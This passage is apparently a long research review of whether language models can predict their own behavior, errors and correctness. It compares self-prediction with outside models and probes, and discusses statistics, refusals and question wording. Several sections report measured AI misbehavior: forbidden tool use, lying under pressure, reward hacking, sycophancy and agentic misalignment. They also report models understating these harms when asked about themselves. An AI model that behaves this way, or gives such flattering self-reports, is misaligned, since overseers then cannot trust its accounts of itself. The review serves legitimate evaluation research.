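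1. The target model responds to tens of thousands of prompts, with 30 responses to each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognizing it.
3. Claude edits the prompt in various ways to find the cause. The target responds to each edited version, and another model counts how often the behavior occurs.
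4. Claims state that a certain edit would change the frequency of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. A claim is labeled true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Edits with effects in between are left out.

For example, when Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), it misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. After the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. That is a change of 83 percentage points, so the claim that renaming the parameters matters is true. False claims usually sound plausible too, because they come from edits that Claude thought worth testing.

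The labels depend on measured rates, not on Claude's opinion about the cause. For the test sets, Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and effects they couldn't reproduce. They also balanced true and false claims, so a constant guess scores about 50%. To save money, they used only 10 responses per version for the training data. The difference between two rates near 50% then has a standard error of about 22 points, compared with 13 points for 30 responses, so some of the training labels are probably wrong.

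The target sees its own transcript, including its response, and then judges whether a claim is true or false. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. The larger model did its own investigations, so it was not just learning from a stronger investigator.

Both models improved substantially on held-out claims, whether the claims came from the same mix of conversations or from PETRI, a tool that stages conversations to provoke bad behavior. The key baseline is Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts and judged the same claims without any training on the target. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so chance is 0.5. The trained models were within 0.03 of Opus on every set. On the main set, Qwen3-8B scored 0.001 lower than Opus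 and Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.013 higher, and the intervals for both differences include zero.

They also tested the models on hints, which the training did not target. After a model gives an answer that agrees with a hint in the prompt, it must say whether removing the hint would change that answer. One set of cases adds the user's opinion to Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and the other adds a suggested answer to MMLU questions. Half the cases in each set are positive, so accuracy can be calculated from the reported true and false positive rates.

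| Target and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Reddit | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, MMLU | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change in nearly every case, and Qwen3.5-397B almost never did, which is why three of the four starting scores equal the constant guess. The larger model still rarely predicted a change after training, so its accuracy may understate how well it can tell the cases apart, and AUROC is a better measure. Opus has an advantage on MMLU because the hint was correct in many of the negative cases. A model that can answer those questions correctly can guess that the target would have given the same answer without the hint.

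Opus is a different kind of outsider from GPT-4o in the earlier experiment. It is far more capable than Qwen3-8B but had only one transcript to go on. It did about as well as the trained targets, so a capable model can get most of this information from the transcript. But equal scores don't prove that Opus and the targets use the same information. If a combined prediction beat both, that would show that the target has information that Opus lacks.

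The trained models did beat Opus slightly, by 0.015 for the smaller model and 0.033 for the larger, when Karvonen and colleagues put back the claims they had filtered out. Most of the gain came from claims with a vague mechanism. This could indicate privileged access, but the models may equally have learned from about 40,000 examples which kinds of edit tend to matter.

Cross-training can separate these explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct once on claims about Qwen and once on claims about Llama. They used 23,944 examples and the same training settings each time, then tested each trained model on 1,497 claims about Qwen or 1,392 about Llama. Neither model beat the other on claims about itself. The interval for the comparison with Opus on the Qwen claims is only about 0.02 either way, so a test of this size should have detected a large lead but could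 have missed a very small one.

The labels describe the target's behavior before training, so a change in that behavior during training might have hidden an advantage in predicting itself. To reduce this problem, another version of Qwen3-8B was trained with a penalty on changes in its ordinary behavior. Its behavior hardly changed, and its predictions were no better.

The same study also let an outsider, Opus, use any of three tools that describe the target model's activations in words. The tools didn't raise its AUROC for Gemma, which was 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. One tool's descriptions included the causal link between the edited text and the behavior for only 0.6% of the true claims. The information may be absent from the activations, or present in a form that these tools can't read.

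### A lead on hints

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used MMLU questions and much the same hint task as *Introspective Coupling*. They found that Qwen3-8B, after training, predicted its own answers much better than a second model did. Qwen correctly predicted both whether its answer would change and what it would become in 83.4% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task, was right about Qwen in 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was right about itself in 8.9%.

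| | Karvonen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cause | Many kinds of edit, mostly to real conversations | A hint at the end of a multiple-choice question |
| Prediction | Whether a behavior's frequency would change by at least 30 points | Whether the answer would change, and the new answer |
| Measured behavior | Rates over 10 or 30 sampled responses | The single most likely answer |
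| Lead for the target | None | 25 points |

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model has to learn the target's general habits before it can use any privileged information, which would take more data when the causes are so varied. Li and colleagues report a finding that counts somewhat against the second idea. In a separate task, describing what a model's internal features respond to, the target's advantage was greatest when there was little data. With 0.8% of the training features, the target reached 71% of its final score on one measure, while an outsider reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

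The form of the question seems to explain this better. Qwen can find out what it would say without the hint by answering the question with the hint removed, which it does in an ordinary forward pass. Llama has to know which wrong answers Qwen tends to give. This is the two-step method again, with a comparison in place of the second letter. Qwen has no such shortcut on the broader claims, because no single pass can show whether renaming a parameter would move an error rate by 30 points. This explanation fits both of these results and the one on "Are you sure?". It doesn't explain why there was no lead on planted opinions in the earlier study, since that is also a hint task.

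Part of the lead could come from capability, since Qwen3-8B may be better at predicting hint effects for any target. Li and colleagues also ran the test with Llama as the target and conclude that models "generally" explain themselves better than other models can. The outsider in their hint test appears to be the base version of Llama, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, while Karvonen and colleagues used the version that has.

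### Close relatives of the target

The task of describing internal features includes a control that the other experiments lack. Li and colleagues took directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, each of which responds to some kind of text, such as the names of cities. They fed each direction into a model as if it were a word, and trained the model to describe what the direction responds to. Another model graded the descriptions from 0 to 100 against reference labels.

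| Model giving the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, converter trained in advance | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, converter starting from random values | 63.9 |

The target beats Qwen but not its own predecessor, Llama 3 8B, so a different model can have the same advantage if it is similar enough to the target. Li and colleagues observe that similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one explains the other, and the two rows for Llama 70B support this. The larger model needs a converter because its activations have a different size, and training that converter to align the two models' activations recovers about ten points. Much of an unrelated model's disadvantage here comes from lacking a way to read the target's activations.

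In a further test, they copied activations from one prompt into another, for example from a sentence about Rome into one about Paris, and asked the predictor whether the output would change and to what. Qwen scored 64.0% predicting itself, and Llama scored 54.1% predicting Qwen. Since the predictor again receives an activation as part of its input, Qwen's lead may come partly from the same problem.

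The "self" in both studies is also approximate. Li and colleagues score the trained Qwen against the behavior of the original Qwen, so the best predictor is a close relative of the target, not the target itself. The natural next control for text-only questions is to train a sibling model on the target's records. The OLMo models that Song and colleagues used would be good candidates because they learned from the same data in different orders. If a sibling predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself, the target's lead over an unrelated model would be evidence of similarity, not of access to itself.

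### Explanations by the model and by outsiders

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compare models with outsiders in another way, through the explanations they write. A model makes a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A separate predictor model then guesses what the first model would decide about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

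$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

This is the rescaled score from earlier, with the uninformed predictor in place of the constant guess. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.25. A negative value means the explanations lower accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including medical records, employee records and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, a case is a short list of features, and the two cases in a pair differ in at most two of them. Averaged over five predictors, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalized gain of 0.11 to 0.37.

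Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain each decision, using only models that had made the same one. The deciding model's own explanations helped the predictors more, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers attribute this to self-knowledge that an outside observer can't access.

A simpler possibility is that the deciding model sees text that the outsider does not. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if that reasoning is still in the context when the model explains itself, the model can summarize it. The reasoning is evidently informative, because Mayne and colleagues reach the same main conclusion when predictors read it instead of the explanation. An advantage from this source is not privileged access, because anyone who could see the text could use it. A fair comparison would show the outsider the same reasoning, or use models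 that answer without writing out their reasoning.

Similarity could also produce the result without any reasoning text. Two models that make the same decision about one patient may have weighted age and cholesterol quite differently. The outside model then explains the decision by its own rule, which gives the wrong prediction for the next patient. The deciding model only has to explain how it would judge the case now, and it is likely to judge the next one similarly. Matching the outside models on many decisions instead of one would reduce this difference.

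The benefit of self-explanations also depends on the task. When Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors the untrained Qwen models' explanations of their own unexpected behavior, the predictions didn't improve. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the tables are the easier case. Only a few features could explain a medical decision, whereas almost any phrase in a long conversation could cause an odd response.

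## Predicting whether one's own answer will be correct

A model can also predict whether it will answer a question correctly. If these predictions were reliable, users could check the doubtful answers and trust the rest. But language models tend to fail on the same questions, so a predictor that can judge how hard a question is will be good at predicting whether almost any model will answer it correctly.

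The two models in this invented example agree on eight questions out of ten.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Model B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

Someone who knows only B's results can predict A's by copying them, and will be right 80% of the time. Always predicting "correct" would be right 60% of the time, so copying B has a rescaled score of 0.50. If A had made these predictions about itself, they would look like solid self-knowledge. But copying B is always wrong on questions 6 and 7, where the models' results differ. This is true of any two models on the questions where their results differ, because an answer is either right or wrong.

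### Two models with different training data

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic to output the probability that they knew the answer to a question. The models are now very old, but the researchers already tried to separate self-knowledge from difficulty. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and counted how many were right. On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, predicted with an AUROC of 0.864 (chance is 0.5). On grade-school math problems, which were not included in the training, its AUROC was 0.624.

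The predictions also responded to context. The 52-billion-parameter model put its chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 at 18%, and at 78% when the prompt included an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The increase is sensible, but anyone judging how hard the question was would also raise their estimate after seeing the article.

To test for self-knowledge, Kadavath and colleagues used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data. Model A's training data included four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, while model B's included one copy of it and a larger amount of ordinary web text. In the TriviaQA test set, A correctly answered 650 questions that B did not, and B correctly answered 826 that A did not.

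| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average prediction for itself | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's average prediction for itself | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave probabilities about six points higher to the questions it could answer itself. If the models judged only general difficulty, both would give higher probabilities to the same group of questions.

The researchers then trained each model on both sets of records. The two models tied at predicting A's correctness, with an AUROC of 0.863. B scored 0.872 at predicting its own correctness, and A scored 0.846 at predicting B's. The researchers called these results "mixed but encouraging". A model predicting itself led by an average of 0.013, which is small enough that differences between training runs could explain it.

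### Large models predicting each other

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with much larger models and found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own correctness. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on about 10,000 records of correct and incorrect answers to MMLU questions. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

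Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little self-knowledge of this kind. But they report that Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well as either model. A tie between two predictors that don't clearly beat this constant guess is weak evidence about self-knowledge. Accuracy also ignores differences in confidence. A predictor that gives Llama a 55% chance of being correct on hard questions and a 95% chance on easy ones provides useful information, but it predicts "correct" every time, so its accuracy is the same as the constant guess's.

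When the predictors were also given the response, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether each model had answered correctly. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the correct answers, which lets it check the response.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence of shared difficulty. They trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models and compared it with copies that were each trained on one model's records. When predicting from the question alone, the one trained on all eight was about 2 points more accurate, so other models' records help to predict the target. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) reports a similar result for predicting when a model will make something up. After controlling for cues in the question, it found that the model's own awareness contributed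 much less than earlier work had reported.

### Testing only where models disagree

Shared difficulty could also hide self-knowledge, because an outside model's success on a question predicts the target's so well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this effect in *Masked by Consensus*, using three models of similar size (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) and five datasets.

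| Dataset | Subject | Questions | Questions on which a pair of models disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Facts | 10,000 | 1,588 to 2,320 |
| HotpotQA | Facts | 10,000 | 1,592 to 1,802 |
| Mintaka | Facts | 4,000 | 805 to 973 |
| MATH | Math | 10,000 | 2,519 to 2,967 |
| GSM1K | Math | 1,000 | 142 to 216 |

The researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a target model will answer a question correctly. The models do not state any predictions themselves. Each probe uses the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has begun to answer. A self-probe uses the target's own activations, while an outside probe uses another model's activations on the same question. If the self-probe predicted better, that would show that the target's activations contain extra information, but not that the target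 can use it to make a prediction.

On the full datasets, self-probes had almost no lead, except for Gemma's on factual questions, which led by about 0.02 in AUROC. But Gemma's activations were also the best outside source in seven of nine factual comparisons, so they may be more informative about questions in general.

Any two of the models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. A probe on an outside model could therefore do well by detecting whether that model would answer correctly. To remove this advantage, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions but scored them only on those where exactly one of the two models was right. They didn't train on these questions alone, because a probe could then learn to predict that the target is right whenever the outside model is wrong.

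On this subset, self-probes scored higher than the outside probe in all nine factual comparisons, and every lead was statistically significant. The lead was roughly 5% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside model, all nine leads were between 0.015 and 0.034, and seven remained significant. The self-probes had no lead on math questions.

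Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what a particular model remembers, whereas the difficulty of a math problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect. The lead on factual questions is near zero in the network's early layers and grows in later ones, which fits this account. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. This suggests a limit to what such a signal can reveal, since a model can also recall a false association.

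Another possible explanation for the math result is that the models wrote out their solutions, and the activations at the end of the question may contain no information about an error made partway through the solution.

### What the selection does to the scores

Keeping only disagreements changes how often the target is right. If the target's accuracy is $a$, the other model's is $b$, and they disagree on a share $d$ of questions, the target is right on this share of the disagreements:

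$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a-b}{2d}$$

Suppose the target answers 70% of questions correctly, the other model answers 55% correctly, and exactly one of them is correct on 25%. The target is then right on 80% of those questions and the other model on 20%. A predictor could score 80% on them by always picking the stronger model. AUROC avoids this because it depends only on how a probe ranks the questions.

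Even with AUROC, an outside probe is at a disadvantage on these questions. The outside model's result is always the opposite of the target's, so anything the probe has learned about the outside model's success lowers the probe's score. In the invented example, predicting A's results by copying B's scores 0% on questions 6 and 7, while a coin flip averages 50% without any knowledge of A. A self-probe therefore has to beat chance as well as the outside probe.

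The self-probes barely predict whether the model's answer will be correct. Ashuach and colleagues report each self-probe's lead over the outside probe both in absolute terms and as a share of the distance from the outside probe's score to a perfect score of 1, so the reader can calculate both scores. Gemma's lead on TriviaQA is 0.034, or 6.8% of that distance. The distance is therefore 0.034/0.068 = 0.50, which means the outside probe scored 0.50 and Gemma's self-probe about 0.53. The same calculation for all nine factual comparisons gives self-probe scores between about 0.50 and 0.57. These are averages over layers, and the best single layers reach about 0.53 to 0.59.

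Difficulty alone can also raise a score above 0.50 for one model. When exactly one of two models is right on every question, a ranking by difficulty that scores 0.66 for one model must score 0.34 for the other. The MATH results look somewhat like this, with self-probes at about 0.66 for Gemma and 0.38 for Llama. Averaging the scores of both models in a pair cancels this effect. The nine factual scores average about 0.54, which suggests a small amount of model-specific information, but the cancellation is only approximate because the scores may not come from matching pairs.

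Ashuach and colleagues consider the objection that disagreements are simply harder questions. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the outside probes lost more. The reversal of the outside model's results would also hurt the outside probes more, so their reply doesn't rule out the reversal as an explanation. Their full-dataset tests include an embedding model, which turns text into numbers and does not answer questions. Scoring a probe on that model over the same disagreements would help test this explanation, because the embedding model has no results to reverse.

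The smaller samples matter most for GSM1K, where an AUROC near 0.50 on 142 to 216 questions has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05. A lead of 0.02 would be undetectable there, so the finding for math depends almost entirely on MATH. For 2,000 factual questions, the standard error is about 0.013, close to the smallest reported leads, although comparing two probes on the same questions cancels some of the error.

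### Answering or delegating

A model's choices can also reveal whether it expects to be right. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests this with the Delegate Game. Ackerman first gives a model a set of questions to find out which ones it answers correctly. In the game, the model sees 50 other questions and which of them a simulated teammate got right. For each new question, it then either answers or delegates to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible as a team. A model that knows which questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate them.

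The main measure is the partial correlation between the model's decision to answer and its correctness on the earlier test. Ackerman controls for several signs of difficulty:

- the subject of the question and the type of answer it needs
- human ratings of difficulty, where the dataset has them
- the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters
- for some models, their own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer

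Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation with correctness never exceeded 0.3, and it was significant on all four sets for few models. The correlation was higher, up to nearly 0.5, when Ackerman used the entropy of the model's answer on the earlier test instead of correctness. Entropy is the more sensitive measure because a model can be confident and wrong.

Signs of difficulty were often as good at predicting delegation as correctness or entropy were, but nearly 30% of the signs that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, even though they did better than average on them.

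In an interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Ackerman measured success by how much a model's accuracy on the questions it kept exceeded its accuracy on the full set. Eight of 11 models succeeded on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. These sets differ in subject and format, so he made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. The accuracy gain shrank substantially on the short-answer science questions, and several models that had failed on the original SimpleQA succeeded on the multiple-choice version.

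The improvement in accuracy depends partly on how readily a model delegates and on whether its answers change between the test and the game, so the difference between formats may not mean that models need to see the options to judge whether they know the answer. A model that guesses again on a multiple-choice question has at least a 25% chance of being right, but almost no chance on a short factual question. When Ackerman measured only whether the decision to delegate matched earlier correctness, the formats differed much less. In the later study, the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

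Ackerman also considered whether preparing an answer might interfere with the model's choice to delegate, even if the model does not assess itself. He tested a version in which the model first outputs only its decision and sees the question again if it chooses to answer. The correlations with entropy became smaller but generally remained.

He acknowledges that he cannot rule out other surface cues, or that developers trained some models to predict which kinds of question they do badly on. He argues that such training is unlikely to explain everything, because models from several companies succeed, even on obscure facts. This argument is only partly convincing, since a general rule such as "I often get exact dates wrong" would work on obscure questions too.

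The controls also omit the most important confound here, which is how hard a question is for language models in general. They estimate how hard it is for people, and questions that are hard for people are not always hard for models. Ackerman already has the results of 17 models on the same questions, so he could control for the other models' average score on each question. If the correlation remained, it would be much better evidence that a model has some information about its own chances of answering correctly.

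## Question wording, answer format and refusals

A model can fail a self-prediction question by refusing to answer or by answering in the wrong format. In tests by Binder and colleagues, the untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions. They sometimes replied that a language model can't predict what it would have said, or gave a whole word when the question asked for one character. The fine-tuned models answered most questions properly. Since every unusable reply counted as an error, some of the rise in accuracy after training came from giving usable answers more often.

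### How much of the gain refusals can explain

The compliance rate is the share of questions to which a model gives a usable answer. When refusals count as errors, accuracy is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{accuracy}=\text{compliance rate}\times\text{accuracy on answered questions}$$

The study's text gives no separate compliance rate for GPT-4o. If the rate were, for example, 80% before training and 100% after, GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 32.6% before training would mean it was right on about 41% (32.6/0.80) of the questions it answered. The drop in refusals would account for about 8 of the 17 percentage points it gained.

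The last column below shows how low a model's compliance before training would have to be for refusals to explain its whole gain, assuming it answered every question after training.

| Model | Before training | After training | Compliance that would explain the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 66% |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.3% | 37.3% | 44% |

A compliance rate of "about half" is uncomfortably close to these figures. If the untrained Llama answered exactly half of the questions, it got 53% of those right, which is higher than its score after training.

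Refusals probably explain less than that for GPT-4o. Before training, it scored 77.5% on whether its choice would fall within a given set of options, so it must have answered at least 77.5% of those questions. Its accuracy on the second character rose from 19.0% to 49.8%, and refusals could explain all of that rise only if it had answered just 38% of the letter questions before training. That is possible, since a model can go wrong on letter questions by giving the whole word. Compliance rates for each property, before and after training, would settle the matter.

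A control elsewhere in the study is some evidence that models learn more than the format from self-prediction training. Binder and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks but put worked examples in each prompt, so that the model could learn the tasks without predicting itself. They then tested it on a task closely resembling self-prediction, taken from another dataset. The control scored 26%, the same as the original GPT-4o, and the version trained on self-prediction scored 41%. They did not run the control on the main test sets, which would have shown how much of the 17-point gain there comes from familiarity with the format.

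### Ways of scoring a refusal

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, refuses the other 20, and gets 33 right. Its accuracy is 33% if refusals count as errors and 41% if they are left out. Refusals can also be replaced with the most common answer. If that answer is right for 30% of the refused questions, accuracy is (33 + 6) / 100 = 39%. This is the fairest number to compare with the majority-answer baseline, because both then include an answer to every question.

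Leaving refusals out of the accuracy calculation can make training look harmful. A test might have 50 yes-or-no questions and 50 letter questions. Before training, the model gets 30 of the yes-or-no questions right and refuses all the letter questions. After training, it answers every question, getting the same 30 right plus 10 of the letter questions. Its accuracy on answered questions falls from 60% to 40%, even though it gets 10 more questions right. If refusals count as errors, accuracy rises from 30% to 40%. On the questions the model answered both times, accuracy stays at 60%.

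Binder and colleagues count refusals as errors to guard against a model that refuses when it is certain of its behavior, though they saw no sign of this. A model that refuses when it is unsure seems the greater danger, because excluding its refusals would inflate its score. Counting refusals as errors is safer if a study reports only one number, but reporting both accuracy on answered questions and the compliance rate is more informative.

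Replies in the wrong format are harder to score. If the model answers "Lion" when asked for the second character, a lenient scorer could take the "i" and mark it correct. But the model may simply have answered the animal question, which the property questions are meant to prevent.

Refusals matter much less when researchers compare two trained models. In the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a reader objected that fine-tuning often raises a score without improving the ability behind it. One of the researchers conceded that getting models to follow the format and attempt the task at all was "a big confounder", but replied that the gap between self-trained and cross-trained models still needed explaining. This is a good reply. Both models learned the format from the same examples, and refusals can add no more to the gap than the difference between the two compliance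 rates. If Llama answered 99% of the questions about itself and GPT-4o answered 95%, refusals could explain at most 4 of Llama's 16.7 points. (Addressing GPT-4o as "you" in questions about Llama is a separate problem, which equal compliance doesn't remove.)

Compliance can also depend on how researchers run a model. Blandfort and Pawar showed Claude Sonnet 5 its own record of forbidden tool use and asked it to predict the rest. It answered when reasoning was switched on and refused when it was off.

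### More flattering answers about oneself

Even when a model answers, the question's wording can change the rate it predicts. On the six evaluations in Blandfort and Pawar where a high rate means harmful behavior, asking about the model itself instead of AI agents in general lowered the predicted rate by 0.15 on average (interval 0.11 to 0.19). When the model could see the exact test questions, the drop was 0.09 (interval 0.07 to 0.12).

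The table gives the average error when the model sees only a description, as predicted rate minus measured rate. A negative number means that the models understated the behavior. (Rounding accounts for small mismatches in the last column.)

| Behavior | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −0.08 | +0.05 | −0.13 |
| Reward hacking | −0.02 | +0.31 | −0.32 |
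| Breaking airline policy | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| Forbidden tools | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Lying under pressure | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Agentic misalignment | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| MMLU accuracy | −0.08 | −0.15 | +0.07 |

The last row shows that naming the model raises the prediction when a high rate reflects well on it, so models don't simply give lower numbers about themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory, but the shift is in the same direction for all six harmful behaviors.

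A more flattering answer isn't always less accurate. On reward hacking, the models' answers about themselves were almost exactly right on average, while their answers about AI in general were 31 points too high. Across all the evaluations, asking about AI in general instead of the model itself moves the average error from −0.19 to −0.07. But the typical size of an error, ignoring its direction, is 0.27 for the general question and 0.25 for the question about the model itself. With the exact test questions, the sizes are 0.24 and 0.23. Blandfort and Pawar call the general question with the exact test questions the best-calibrated form they found, which is fair as a statement about bias, but its individual predictions are no closer to the truth.

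The flattering shift can also lower the correlation with behavior if it pushes answers down to zero. For example, if a model would otherwise predict 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% for four situations but lowers each answer by 15 points, with a floor of zero, it reports 0%, 0%, 5% and 15%. Its answers no longer distinguish the first two situations.

### Constant answers

When Blandfort and Pawar described situations to models and asked directly whether they would use a forbidden tool, every model said in every situation that it never would. The models' average error of −0.42 means they actually used the forbidden tools about 42% of the time. Their answers about sycophancy were nearly as uniform.

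A model that always predicts "never" can score well on accuracy even though its predictions don't correlate with its behavior. If a model gives in to pushback in 5% of cases overall, ranging from 0% in some academic subjects to 15% in others, predicting "never" for each case is right 95% of the time, and predicting 0% for each subject is off by only 5 percentage points on average. But the prediction is the same for every subject, so it can't correlate with how behavior varies between them. Accuracy is more useful for judging whether a given reply will be sycophantic, and correlation is more useful for finding the subjects where sycophancy is more likely. When models are asked about using forbidden tools, always answering "never" is inaccurate as well as uncorrelated with behavior.

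The average correlation depends on how researchers count constant answers, much as it depends on how they count refusals. Suppose six of ten models always answer zero and the other four each have a correlation of 0.25. Counting the correlation as zero for the six constant models gives an average of 0.10, and leaving those models out gives 0.25. Blandfort and Pawar's rule of counting it as zero is reasonable, because a constant answer doesn't help rank situations. But it means their average of 0.04 for direct questions mixes models that give no ranking with models that give a poor one.

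### Rates and forced choices

A forced choice prevents a model from always denying that it would take an action. The model reads two situations, A and B, and has to say in which one it would be more likely to take the action. The researchers swap the order in half the runs to cancel any preference for one letter. They then use the choices to rank the situations.

| Behavior | Rate, description only | Forced choice, description only | Rate, exact questions | Forced choice, exact questions |
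|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tools | 0.00 | +0.21 | +0.06 | +0.32 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.47 |
| Sycophancy | +0.03 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.32 |
| MMLU accuracy | +0.06 | +0.29 | +0.43 | +0.09 |
| Average over evaluations | +0.04 | +0.22 | +0.24 | +0.22 |

With only a description, the forced choice raises the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.22. The 0.22 excludes demographic bias, where the models did badly on the direct question. Excluding it from both averages would raise the 0.04 to about 0.05. With the exact questions, the forced choice still helps on forbidden tools and lying, but it does much worse than the rate method on MMLU accuracy. This may be because the rate method asks about up to 20 test questions one at a time and averages the answers, which keeps more detail than a choice between two subjects.

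A forced choice gives a ranking but no rates. A model that misbehaves in 2% of one kind of situation and 1% of another can produce the same choices as one with rates of 90% and 40%. The higher correlation also doesn't show self-knowledge, because the study lists no forced choice about AI agents in general to compare it with, and the ordinary question about them already gave a correlation of 0.16 from a description.

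Blandfort and Pawar also tried a method that survey researchers use for sensitive subjects. A respondent sees a list of behaviors and reports only how many apply. Some lists include the sensitive behavior and others don't, so the difference between the average counts estimates its rate without anyone admitting to it. On four evaluations in the development data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behavior (interval −0.09 to 0.10), so letting models avoid an open admission was evidently not enough. The forced choice may work better because comparing two situations is easier than estimating a rate.

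### Rewording the question

The closest thing to a test of paraphrases in Blandfort and Pawar is a set of versions of the direct question in different styles. These are the results for Llama 4 Maverick's predictions of its own forbidden tool use in 23 situations:

| Style | Situations with an answer above zero | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Formal (the standard version) | 0 | undefined |
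| Very formal | 3 | −0.22 |
| Plain | 0 | undefined |
| Informal | 0 | undefined |
| Slang | 1 | +0.37 |
| Slang, with a remark that models do this all the time | 9 | +0.47 |

A researcher who tried only one of these versions of the question could have concluded that the model cannot predict its tool use at all, or that it predicts it fairly well. The +0.37 should be disregarded because it comes from a single nonzero answer. The +0.47 persisted when the researchers repeated the question, but the same wording did not help other models. Qwen3.7 Plus still answered zero throughout, and Llama 3.3 70B reached only 0.14, which the researchers regard as noise.

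Making the question more precise can make the answers worse. When the researchers explained how they measured reward hacking, including that it meant picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to 0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. Wording mattered much less once the models saw the exact test questions. In that setting, the earlier comparison of phrasings gave correlations between 0.32 and 0.38.

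The example prompts in Binder and colleagues' study use more than one framing. One begins "Suppose you were asked the following" and another "Previously, you were asked the following question". The second asks about "the response you gave", although the model hasn't given one. A model could reasonably answer that the conversation contains no earlier response, and the scoring would count that as a failure to predict itself. The first framing could lead to a different refusal, on the grounds that a language model can't know what it would have said. The study doesn't report accuracy or compliance by framing, so readers can't tell how much the wording matters before training.

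They may matter less after training, but the study doesn't test this either. One of the researchers confirmed in the online discussion that training and test questions used the same general templates, so a trained model might have learned to respond to one familiar wording. Training on "suppose you were asked" and testing on "previously, you were asked" would be an easy way to check.

Small details of the instructions could also affect the answers. The letter question includes an example in which the response is "abc" and the model should answer "b". An untrained model that is unsure what to do might copy the "b". Researchers could check this by changing the example and seeing whether the answers change with it.

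### Letters and tokens

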